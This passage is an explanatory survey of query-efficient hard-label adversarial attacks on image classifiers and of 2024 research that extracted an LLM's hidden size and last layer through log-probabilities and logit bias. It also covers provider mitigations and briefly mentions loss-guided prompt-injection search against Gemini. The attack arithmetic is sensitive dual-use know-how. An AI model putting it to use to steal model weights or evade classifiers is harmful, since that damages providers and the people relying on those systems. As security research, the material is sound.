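A third way to reduce the number of queries is to measure the boundary less precisely. To compare two directions, RayS uses about ten queries per direction to find the distance to the boundary. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) only find out which distance is shorter. The attacker tries both directions at the same strength. If only one fools the model, the boundary is closer in that direction. Otherwise, the attacker changes the strength and tries again. When the strength is the median of the likely distances, each direction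 has an even chance of working. If the two outcomes are independent, half of the trials separate the pair, so a comparison takes two trials on average, or four queries. In tests on six ImageNet networks, the average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries. On ResNet-50, the median number of queries for a successful attack fell from 721 with RayS to 273 with ADBA.

### Low-budget results in 2025 and 2026

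By early 2026, an untargeted attack could often succeed with a few dozen queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts from a better guess. Image classifiers tend to be most sensitive to noise at the frequencies where the photo varies most, so the attacker can build a promising first direction from the photo alone, without a query. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along such a direction was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for random noise. The attacker then refines the direction by flipping the sign of whole runs of neighbouring pixels that have the same sign. The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet photos, with each pixel value changing by at most 0.05.

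| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99% | 100% |

With the same limit, the attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of photos sent to four commercial services run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, and took about 20 queries on average. At the Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues quote, 20 queries would cost about five cents.

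However, the limit of 0.05 is fairly loose. It allows each pixel value to change by almost 13 brightness levels, and attacks of this type change nearly every value by the full amount. HopSkipJump's median result on ImageNet after 1,000 queries was a typical change of about six levels. An attacker who needs an unnoticeable change still has to make more queries than the table suggests.

Some recent comparisons also make progress since 2019 look larger than it was. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.5% of photos after 1,000 queries and 21% after 5,000, while Wang and colleagues report 12.7% after 10,000. Both groups attacked a ResNet-50 and limited the change to 0.05. When Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50, the median change needed was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the photos would have met that limit. The network weights and test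 images may differ, but a success rate that hardly changes between 1,000 and 5,000 queries suggests that the later researchers ran HopSkipJump incorrectly. RayS and ADBA are more useful baselines here.

Targeted attacks remain much harder. The attack in Swaminathan and Akgün's *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) starts from a photo of the target class and blends its smooth areas towards the original image. It mostly leaves the photo's edges alone, since they help to keep the target label. This cut the distance between the two images by 60% in 251 queries on average, compared with 845 for the next-best attack. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, the median distance was still 41, or about 27 brightness levels per pixel value, which is plainly visible. At 20,000 queries, after the attack had switched to a version of CGBA, the median distance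 was 4.0. That version of CGBA reached 4.2 on its own, so the better start helps mainly when queries are limited. HopSkipJump again did badly as a baseline, with a median of 79.6 at 20,000 queries, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 10.95.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison that is easier to trust, because their HopSkipJump results fit the original ones. HopSkipJump reached the target class on 51.8% of CIFAR-10 images with 5,000 queries and a limit of 0.03 on the change to each image. Chen and colleagues had reported a median change of 0.028 in a similar test. The GuidedRay attack raised the success rate to 81%.

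Yuan and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty is finding any direction that leads to the target class. On ImageNet, a direction based on a photo from some other class reached the target 0.5% of the time, and one based on a photo of the target class did so 10% of the time. GuidedRay rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the target photo to produce varied directions, and tests each with one query. When a direction works, the attacker refines it with the RayS search. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet was 24.6% after 1,000 queries and 40.2% after 5,000, compared with 18.3% and 35.5% for HopSkipJump. These rates are for changes of up to 0.2, or 51 brightness levels. With 30 photos of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay's rate at 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%.

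Training on adversarial examples still reduced the success of both new attacks. Liu and colleagues' untargeted attack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet photos after 1,000 queries against a network trained this way, about half its rate on the ordinary ResNet-50. GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries fell from 81% to 5.7%.

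## Adding a surrogate to label-only image attacks, 2019 to 2025

An attacker who sees the target's labels can also use a surrogate in two ways. First, attacking the surrogate gives a starting image that may already fool the target. Second, the surrogate's gradient suggests a direction for each later step, and the target's labels show how much to rely on that direction.

### Tilting the random step

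*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) applied the second idea to the Boundary Attack by tilting the attack's random sideways step towards the surrogate's gradient, so the attacker tries promising directions more often.

Suppose the step is 70% random and 30% surrogate gradient, the recommended mix, and the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's. On an ImageNet photo, the step then has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with the target's gradient, some 15 times the 0.0026 typical of a random step. If the surrogate is useless, the random part still makes progress, though more slowly.

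Brunner and colleagues also describe two ways to favour promising steps without a surrogate. One uses low-frequency noise, and the other uses masks that concentrate the changes in certain regions of the image.

An attacker who fixes the mix of random step and surrogate gradient must choose it before knowing how good the surrogate is. A 30 percent weight on the surrogate gradient is too low if the surrogate is excellent and too high if it is poor.

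### Letting the target set the weight

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, use the target's labels to set the weight. Their attack, Prior-OPT, builds on Sign-OPT, a 2020 attack that, like RayS, looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. Measuring the distance $g(\theta)$ from the original image to the boundary in direction $\theta$ requires a binary search, but checking whether the boundary is nearer in a slightly different direction takes only one query. The attacker goes the same distance in the new direction, and if the label is still wrong, the boundary is nearer that way. Sign-OPT does this for many random changes of direction and adds the changes together, giving each a plus or minus sign according to the result, much as HopSkipJump does.

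With one surrogate, each round of Prior-OPT has six steps:

1. Follow $\theta$ on the surrogate until its label changes, and compute the gradient of its margin there. Ma and colleagues prove that this gives the gradient of the surrogate's own distance to the boundary, up to a constant factor. Call this direction $p$, scaled to length one.
2. Draw random directions and adjust them so that they are perpendicular to $p$ and to one another. The experiments used 200 directions in total, including $p$.
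3. Query the target once for each random direction, and combine these directions by their signs into a single direction $v$, also scaled to length one.
4. Change $\theta$ by a small amount $\sigma$ along $p$ and measure the new distance to the target's boundary by repeated halving. Do the same for $v$.
5. Add the two directions, weighting each by how fast the distance changes along it:

$$v^* = \frac{g(\theta+\sigma p)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p + \frac{g(\theta+\sigma v)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v$$

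6. Move $\theta$ in the direction opposite to $v^*$, which shortens the distance, and search for the best step length.

Step 5 is a projection that gives the combination of $p$ and $v$ closest in direction to the target's true gradient. With several surrogates, the attacker makes their gradients perpendicular too and measures a separate weight for each. Xu and colleagues also built a version of their momentum attack that uses surrogate gradients.

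The message filter shows why the weights matter. Its true gradient points along (−2, −1). Suppose a surrogate suggests (−1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the true gradient, and the only perpendicular direction is (−1, 1). One query per direction shows that both have the right sign. Adding them equally gives (−2, 0), whose cosine is 0.89, worse than the surrogate alone. Measuring the slopes gives weights of three to one, and the weighted sum points exactly along the true gradient.

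The loss can be much greater with many random directions. Ma and colleagues also tested Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries and gives the surrogate one sign and the same weight as each random direction. On a 32-by-32 colour photo with 200 directions, even a perfect surrogate gradient would give this estimate a cosine of 0.07, compared with 0.20 for random directions alone. Prior-Sign-OPT does well with weaker surrogates because it skips the searches in step 4, each of which takes tens of queries.

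### What a surrogate gradient is worth in queries

Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. An attacker without a surrogate can reach the same accuracy by querying more random directions. Setting $\alpha^2$ equal to the expected squared cosine from $B$ labels, given earlier for HopSkipJump, and dropping small terms gives

$$B \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\,\alpha^2 d$$

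For an ImageNet photo with $d = 150{,}528$ and a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1, this comes to 2,364. The surrogate's gradient is therefore as accurate as an estimate from about 2,400 labels, and the attacker can compute a new one at every step without querying the target. The equivalent number of queries grows with the square of the cosine, so it is about 590 a step for a surrogate at 0.05 and about 9,500 for one at 0.2.

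Prior-OPT combines the surrogate with labels. For one surrogate and $q$ directions in total, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared cosine is

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha^2}{d-1}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)+1\right)$$

The table gives the square root of each expected squared cosine, calculated from this formula and the earlier ones for labels and scores. It assumes 200 directions and a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1.

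| Feedback from the target | No surrogate | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.029 | 0.104 |
| Exact scores | 0.036 | 0.106 |

Hiding scores makes the estimate about 20% less accurate without a surrogate and about 2% less accurate with one, because most of the accuracy then comes from the surrogate, whether or not the attacker sees scores. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.022 would make up for the missing scores. The comparison slightly understates the label-only attacker's disadvantage because it leaves out the searches that attacker needs to set the weights, whereas an attacker with scores needs only a query or two for each weight.

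The figure of 2,400 applies to one step and overstates the saving over a whole attack. An attacker without a surrogate would use a few hundred queries per step and take more steps, each less accurate.

It also assumes that the attacker draws random directions from the whole image space. With the enlarged 28-by-28 images described earlier, $d$ is only 2,352. About 150 labels then match the same surrogate if the part of the gradient that such images can represent is half as long as the full gradient, and 37 are enough if they can represent all of it. An attacker can combine a surrogate with a smaller search space, but the surrogate can save fewer queries the more the smaller space has already saved.

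### Results with one to five surrogates

Ma and colleagues attacked eight ImageNet networks, using 1,000 photos, and compared Prior-OPT with 11 other label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump and SurFree. In the untargeted tests, Prior-OPT had the smallest average distance from the original on all eight after 10,000 queries, using two surrogates on five of the networks and one on the other three. The closest competitor each time was SQBA, a 2024 attack that also uses a surrogate. On Inception-v4, the average $\ell_2$ distance was about 3.1 for Prior-OPT, 7.1 for SQBA and 11.6 for HopSkipJump. (These are means, which a few difficult photos can raise, so they are not comparable with the medians that Chen and colleagues reported for HopSkipJump.)

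Sign-OPT is the best baseline for measuring what the surrogate adds, because Prior-OPT is nearly the same attack with surrogates. The table shows the average distance for two targets, ResNet-101 and Swin. ResNet-101 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and Swin is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them. The first surrogate is ResNet-50 for both targets. The other surrogates are convolutional networks when the target is ResNet-101 and vision transformers when it is Swin.

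| Surrogates | ResNet-101, 2,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 21.2 | 4.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 2.6 |

On ResNet-101, one surrogate reduced the distance to 4.2 within 3,000 queries, which is smaller than Sign-OPT achieved with 10,000. On Swin, the same surrogate helped early but made almost no difference by 10,000 queries. Adding ConViT, a vision transformer, halved the distance. ConViT alone reduced it to 5.6, so most of that gain came from using a better surrogate rather than from using two.

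A poor surrogate can make the attack worse. On another vision transformer, ViT, the average distance after 10,000 queries was 4.6 without a surrogate and 5.2 with ResNet-50. Measuring the weight stops the attacker from trusting the surrogate too much, but it uses queries in every round.

Surrogates helped less in targeted attacks. On GC ViT, also a vision transformer, two surrogates raised the success rate after 5,000 queries from 8.5% to 24.7%, but by 20,000 queries Prior-OPT and Sign-OPT had both reached about 61%. Prior-Sign-OPT, the version that needs fewer queries per step, reached 66%. One difficulty is that a direction leading to the target class on the target model may lead to a different class on the surrogate, and the attacker then has to use the surrogate's gradient for that other class.

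Ma and colleagues also tested a version of Prior-OPT without the random directions, leaving only the gradients of two surrogates. Its success rate stopped rising at 12.7% after about 5,000 queries, while the attack using labels alone had reached 61.2% by 20,000. Without random directions, the attacker has no other directions to try once the surrogates' gradients stop helping.

### Starting from an image that fools the surrogate

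When an attack has very few queries, its starting point matters more than its gradient estimates. Label-only attacks often start far from the boundary, and Liu and colleagues note that these poor starting directions are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries.

*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) presents SQBA, which begins with a step along the surrogate's gradient and then moves the result back to the target's decision boundary. SQBA computes the surrogate's gradient at several points between the original image and one that fools the surrogate, and chooses the gradient that brings the current image closest to the original while keeping the target's label wrong. When these steps become very small, the attack switches to HopSkipJump's label-based estimates.

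The table compares SQBA with the best of four earlier attacks at each budget. An attack succeeds if the $\ell_2$ length of the change is at most 10% of the length of the image, or about 13 brightness levels per pixel value for a mid-grey picture. Each cell gives the earlier attack's success rate, then SQBA's with the better of two surrogates.

| Target | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
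|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photos | 8.5% / 38.4% | 10.5% / 52.1% | 60.5% / 82.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, small photos | 26.8% / 72.0% | 32.0% / 83.6% | 85.6% / 97.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 5.5% / 33.8% | 7.5% / 38.2% | 24.6% / 55.2% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 11.4% / 65.5% | 13.6% / 69.2% | 40.8% / 80.9% |

Park and colleagues describe the success rate as about five times higher at 100 and 250 queries. That is true for three of the four targets, but on MobileNet-V2 the ratio is under three. By 1,000 queries the ratio is at most 2.2, because the other attacks have also found good directions by then.

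Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting point by running Prior-OPT with and without a starting image that fools the surrogate. An attack counted as successful if it changed pixel values by an average of about eight brightness levels or less. On ResNet-101, the starting image raised the success rate after 1,000 queries from 42.0% to 94.6%. After 10,000 queries, the rates were 99.5% with the image and 100% without it. On Inception-v4, the starting image reduced the average distance for the first 3,000 queries but slightly increased it after that, perhaps because it led the attack to a less favourable part of the boundary.

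### Searching over surrogates instead of pixels

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) relies much more heavily on surrogates and uses the target's answers mainly to choose among them. The attacker gives each of 20 surrogates a weight and computes an image that fools the weighted group. If that image doesn't fool the target, the attacker raises and lowers one surrogate's weight, computes an image for each change, and tries both. The attacker uses the target's scores to decide which change to keep. The search is over 20 weights instead of the 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet photo. Targeted attacks on VGG-19 that changed each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels succeeded 54% of the time on the first query and 96% within 50 queries.

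When an attacker sees only labels, two failed attempts look the same, so the attacker cannot tell which weights to keep. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by running the search in advance on VGG-19, a model whose scores they could see. They saved the image from each round, then tried the images in order on the real target until one worked, using the target's labels only to check for success.

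They tested this on six networks with 100 photos. On five, the saved images reached the chosen label nearly every time. On the sixth, a large vision transformer (ViT-L-16), the success rate rose from 18% on the first query to 63% by the end of the sequence. Even 63% is high for a targeted label-only attack. GuidedRay, which uses no surrogate, reached 40.2% after 5,000 queries with a much looser limit on changes to the image.

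On the five easier networks, hiding scores gave almost no protection from an attacker with 20 varied surrogates. The surrogates included only one vision transformer, which may explain why ViT-L-16 was harder to fool. Cai and colleagues say that the method needs diverse surrogates, and that these may be hard to find for tasks other than image classification. The method also moves much of the work to the attacker's own hardware, where computing each query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a graphics card.

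### Similar architecture and similar gradients

ResNet-50 worked better as a surrogate against ResNet-101 than against Swin, which suggests that the best surrogate would have the same architecture and training as the target. Miller and Vosoughi (2020) tested this assumption in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*. They trained networks for 90 passes through the data, saved a copy after each pass, and used the copies to build adversarial images. They then tried the images on separately trained targets, without sending any other queries.

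On small photos, the best surrogates were networks taken from well before the end of training, even though they were worse classifiers and so less like the finished target in that respect. A target ResNet-18 classified 15.6% of images correctly when the attacker used a fully trained ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and 2.2% when the surrogate was undertrained. Against GoogLeNet, undertraining the ResNet-18 surrogate reduced the target's accuracy from 26.6% to 5.6%.

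Miller and Vosoughi also conclude that an undertrained surrogate with a different architecture from the target's can beat a fully trained one with the same architecture. Their ImageNet results support this less strongly. Undertraining improved the attack for 22 of the 25 surrogate-target pairs, but for four of the five targets, a fully trained surrogate with the same architecture still beat every undertrained surrogate with a different architecture, though twice only by a small margin. The exception was SENet18, whose accuracy fell to 5.6% under attack from a fully trained surrogate of the same architecture and to 2.3% under attack from an undertrained ResNet-18. Knowing the target's architecture therefore helps in choosing a surrogate, but two networks with the same architecture can differ widely in how well their attacks transfer.

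Two measurements help explain the difference. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's and target's gradients on unaltered images were more similar, measured by their average cosine, and when the surrogate's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) curved less sharply near those images. Together with the choice of surrogate architecture, these measurements accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. In many cases the gradients stayed similar late in training while the attacks got worse, and the finished networks had higher curvature than the best undertrained copies. When the surrogate's loss is strongly curved, the attacker can get stuck at a point that looks good on the surrogate but has no counterpart on the target.

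The two causes may not matter equally in an attack that also uses labels. The conversion into queries depends on the gradient cosine and has no term for architecture or curvature. Prior-OPT takes a new surrogate gradient each round and measures its effect on the target, so the attacker can give that gradient little weight when it stops helping. Miller and Vosoughi tested only attacks without such feedback, so the size of their improvement doesn't show how many queries an undertrained surrogate would save in Prior-OPT.

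The surrogate doesn't need to be trained like the target either. Ma and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, as an image classifier and attacked it. Adding five surrogates with ordinary ImageNet training raised the attack's success rate after 10,000 queries from 19.4% to 89.8%.

Training on adversarial examples makes more of a difference. When Park and colleagues used ordinary surrogates against a ResNet-18 trained this way, SQBA succeeded on 22.5% of images after 1,000 queries, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump, which uses no surrogate. In Ma and colleagues' tests on adversarially trained ResNet-50 targets, Prior-OPT did best with two surrogates that were also adversarially trained. Undertraining would not have helped here, since Miller and Vosoughi found no benefit from it when both networks were adversarially trained.

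## The 2024 model-stealing disclosure and the withdrawal of log-probabilities

Language-model providers used to offer log-probabilities as an ordinary feature. In 2024, two groups independently found that customers could combine them with logit bias to learn details of a model that its owner kept secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta reported the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces.

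### Why the logits reveal the last layer

Just before a language model produces its logits, it has reduced the prompt to a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the hidden state, and $W$ has $l$ rows and $h$ columns. The vocabulary is far larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns, so the $l$ logits can vary in at most $h$ independent ways. A matrix made of many such lists therefore has low rank.

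In a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, one prompt might give the logits (1, 0, 1, 2) and another (0, 1, 1, −1). A third might give (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has two numbers.

For a real model, the attacker collects logits for more than $h$ prompts and counts how many of the lists are independent. Rounding errors keep any list from being an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a set of lists and measures how much the lists vary along each. This variation drops sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method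 was right to within one for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

The same calculation recovers the last layer $W$ up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$, so the attacker gets $WG$ instead of $W$. Logits alone can't fully determine $G$, because a model with $WG$ as its last layer could produce identical logits if its earlier layers compensated for $G$.

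### Getting logits from five log-probabilities

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned every logit. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. With a large enough bias, a user could bring any token into the top five and read its log-probability.

Suppose $R$ is the likeliest token for some prompt, and the user adds a bias $B$ to another token, $i$. The interface returns log-probabilities $y_R$ and $y_i$ for the two tokens. The softmax subtracts the same amount from both, so that amount cancels when the user takes the difference:

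$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

If $B$ is 15 and the interface returns log-probabilities of −3.05 for $R$ and −0.05 for $i$, then the original logit of $R$ was 12 higher than that of $i$. Each query can cover four tokens, with $R$ in the fifth place, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who only wants the hidden size $h$ can use fewer queries per prompt, since slightly more than $h$ tokens are enough.

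OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models, and confirmed that every hidden size they found was correct.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
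| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers took only a small part of each model. They did not extract the last three layers, to keep those weights secure, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 sizes. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers before the last one and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The hidden size, however, gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which providers often keep secret.

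Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of output probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the hidden size at 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have made the count too high, though this explanation requires about 500 faulty outputs. They mention 4,608, a sum of two powers of two, as a less likely alternative, although it fits the measurement without any faulty outputs. Their estimate that the model had about 7 billion parameters is weaker still, because it assumes that the hidden size is 4,096 and that the model is not a mixture of experts, a design with many more parameters for the same hidden size.

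They also found a way to recover the logits for later prompts from only part of each list. In the four-token example, suppose the attacker already has the first two lists and learns only the first two logits, 2 and 3, of a new prompt. The new list must then be twice the first plus three times the second, so the remaining logits are 5 and 1. In a real model, once the attacker has $h$ complete lists, each new prompt needs only about $h$ logits. With a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 1/25 of the full list.

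### What the providers changed

OpenAI had already blocked one way of collecting scores in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt. The combination had given them scores for every token of a long prompt in one query. After the 2024 disclosure, OpenAI also stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. Customers could still use a bias to change which token the model chose, but they could no longer use it to bring unlikely tokens into the top five log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that Google also made the attack harder or more expensive, but they don't describe how.

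OpenAI's change resembles a remedy that they proposed, which was to forbid requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. They estimated that the attack was ten times cheaper with both. Their other proposals were:

- **Removing logit bias.** This is the simplest remedy, but developers use the feature to control what a model writes. A provider could instead let them ban particular tokens, which would keep some of the benefit and still stop the attack.
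- **Changing the model.** A designer could split the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step between, so that the logits no longer have low rank. This makes the model less efficient. A cheaper trick is to widen the finished last layer and feed random noise into the extra part. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look as if it had a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768.
- **Adding noise to the logits.** Enough noise would stop the attack but could make the model less useful. The small errors that come from storing weights at lower precision are not enough. At 8 bits and at 4 bits, the attack found the hidden size of LLaMA-7B with the same number of queries as before.
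- **Limiting or detecting queries.** A provider could cap the number of biased requests for any one prompt. To stop an attacker from using several accounts, it would have to track requests across all its customers, which raises privacy problems. It could also look for suspicious patterns, though attackers have often got past detectors of this kind.

### Recovering the logits without log-probabilities

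Hiding the log-probabilities does not hide the logits if the user can still add a bias. Suppose the software always picks the likeliest token, $R$. The user adds a bias $b$ to token $i$ and raises it until the model picks $i$ instead. The switch happens when $z_i + b$ reaches $z_R$, so the bias at that point is

$$b^\star = z_R - z_i$$

This is the hidden gap between the two logits. The user can find it by repeated halving, as the attacker did with the message filter. The number of queries is

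$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{range}}{\text{precision}}\right)$$

If the gap lies between 0 and 30 and the attacker wants to know it to within 0.03, there are 1,000 possible intervals, and ten queries are enough to find the right one. Because the attacker adds the bias directly to a logit, they can also learn the scale from these answers, which they couldn't do from the message filter's labels.

Carlini and colleagues tested several ways of recovering logits. The table gives their averages. Each extra bit of precision halves the error.

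| Interface returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Four tokens compared with the likeliest | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability | One token's logit lowered by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Repeated halving, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens at once, biased by midpoints | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens at once, balanced | 3.7 | 18.0 |

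The second method works because lowering one token's logit leaves more probability for the others. If the token had a probability of 10%, lowering its logit by 1 makes the top token about 7% more likely, and an attacker can calculate the 10% from that increase. An interface that returned only one log-probability and allowed only this one small bias would therefore still expose every logit, though less precisely.

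The last two methods extract more information from each answer. The attacker biases up to 300 tokens in one query, and the token the model returns must have a biased logit at least as high as each of the others. After many queries, these comparisons leave only a narrow range for each logit. The simpler version sets each bias from the midpoint of the remaining range, but the model then returns some tokens far more often than others. The better version adjusts the biases so that every token has a similar chance of being returned, which makes each answer harder to predict and therefore more informative.

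A choice among 300 tokens reveals at most $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits, compared with one bit when the attacker biases a single token. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, any method needs at least about three queries per logit to reach 18 bits of precision. The best method used 3.7, so a better one could save at most about 0.7 queries per logit.

Hiding the log-probabilities multiplied the number of queries needed per logit by about 15, but the recovered values were still accurate enough for most purposes. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the outputs needed to map a model like GPT-3.5 would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and $16,000 without. The $16,000 estimate assumes eight queries per logit; at 3.7 queries, the cost falls to about $7,600. An attacker could also use recovered logits as scores in a search for jailbreaks, but these figures don't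 measure how much that would raise the search's success rate.

Removing logit bias is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias, although Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might leak the same information. OpenAI still documents a bias of −100 to 100 for its Chat Completions interface, with an effect that varies by model. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Azure service lists both logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

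### Other places where scores leak

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. The service reports the loss on those examples, which for text is usually the negative average log-probability of the correct tokens. A provider can therefore hide log-probabilities in its main interface and still reveal similar information through fine-tuning.

*Fun-tuning* (2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini models. The researchers used reported losses to guide a search for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the model will read. The attacks succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on a standard benchmark. The paper quotes a remedy that restricts the learning rate and requires at least four examples in each training batch, so that a customer cannot match a reported loss to a single input.

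Ordinary log-probabilities also reveal the numerical format of a model's logits. Each format has limited precision, and converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues searched for a shift that turned the returned values back into numbers that a given format can represent. Twenty log-probabilities from a single request were enough to identify the format. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The method requires no logit bias, so OpenAI's 2024 change doesn't prevent it.

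Log-probabilities can expose the user's data too. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined the top logits of models answering yes-or-no questions about images. The top two carried information about image noise, which can legitimately affect the answer. Larger but still moderate sets also carried information about image features irrelevant to the question. Someone who sees the top 20 log-probabilities might therefore learn something about a private photo that the written answer leaves out. A provider reduces that risk by returning fewer of them.

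### What providers return in late 2026

According to a 2026 article republished by O'Reilly, Google provides the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI provides no log-probabilities for GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided any. The article is out of date on OpenAI and omits important limits on Google's service.

Whether OpenAI's models return log-probabilities depends on whether they are reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 do have it. Terra reasons by default, so a developer who wants log-probabilities from it has to turn reasoning off and accept answers that may be worse.

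The same distinction appeared within the GPT-5 series. The error message that rules out log-probabilities for reasoning models applied to the original GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, at least for the chosen token. Requests for two or more alternatives produced server errors on GPT-5.2 and 5.4, although a request for 20 later worked for one user on GPT-5.4. The errors look more like service faults than a deliberate policy.

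Google, by contrast, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Google Cloud's reference documentation describes a reply containing the log-probability of each chosen token and a ranked list of alternatives. The software library LangChain gives the permitted number of alternatives as 1 to 20, which agrees with the O'Reilly article.

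Developers have found the service less dependable than this suggests. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a daily limit on log-probability requests after three calls. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes almost a year of intermittent access. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer interface omits the log-probability settings. The version-specific evidence covers Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, so it doesn't establish what each Gemini 4 model returns.

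The O'Reilly article is the main evidence for Anthropic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support, since it tracked log-probabilities from ten providers in 2025 and Anthropic was not among them.

Chauvin and colleagues also tested OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. They counted each model at each provider as one endpoint, and 164 of the 710 endpoints that replied (23%) returned log-probabilities. Those 164 included open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, returned five log-probabilities per token, and most other providers returned 20. Such limits do little to protect an open-weight model, since anyone with suitable hardware can run it and see every logit.

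| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI's guide |
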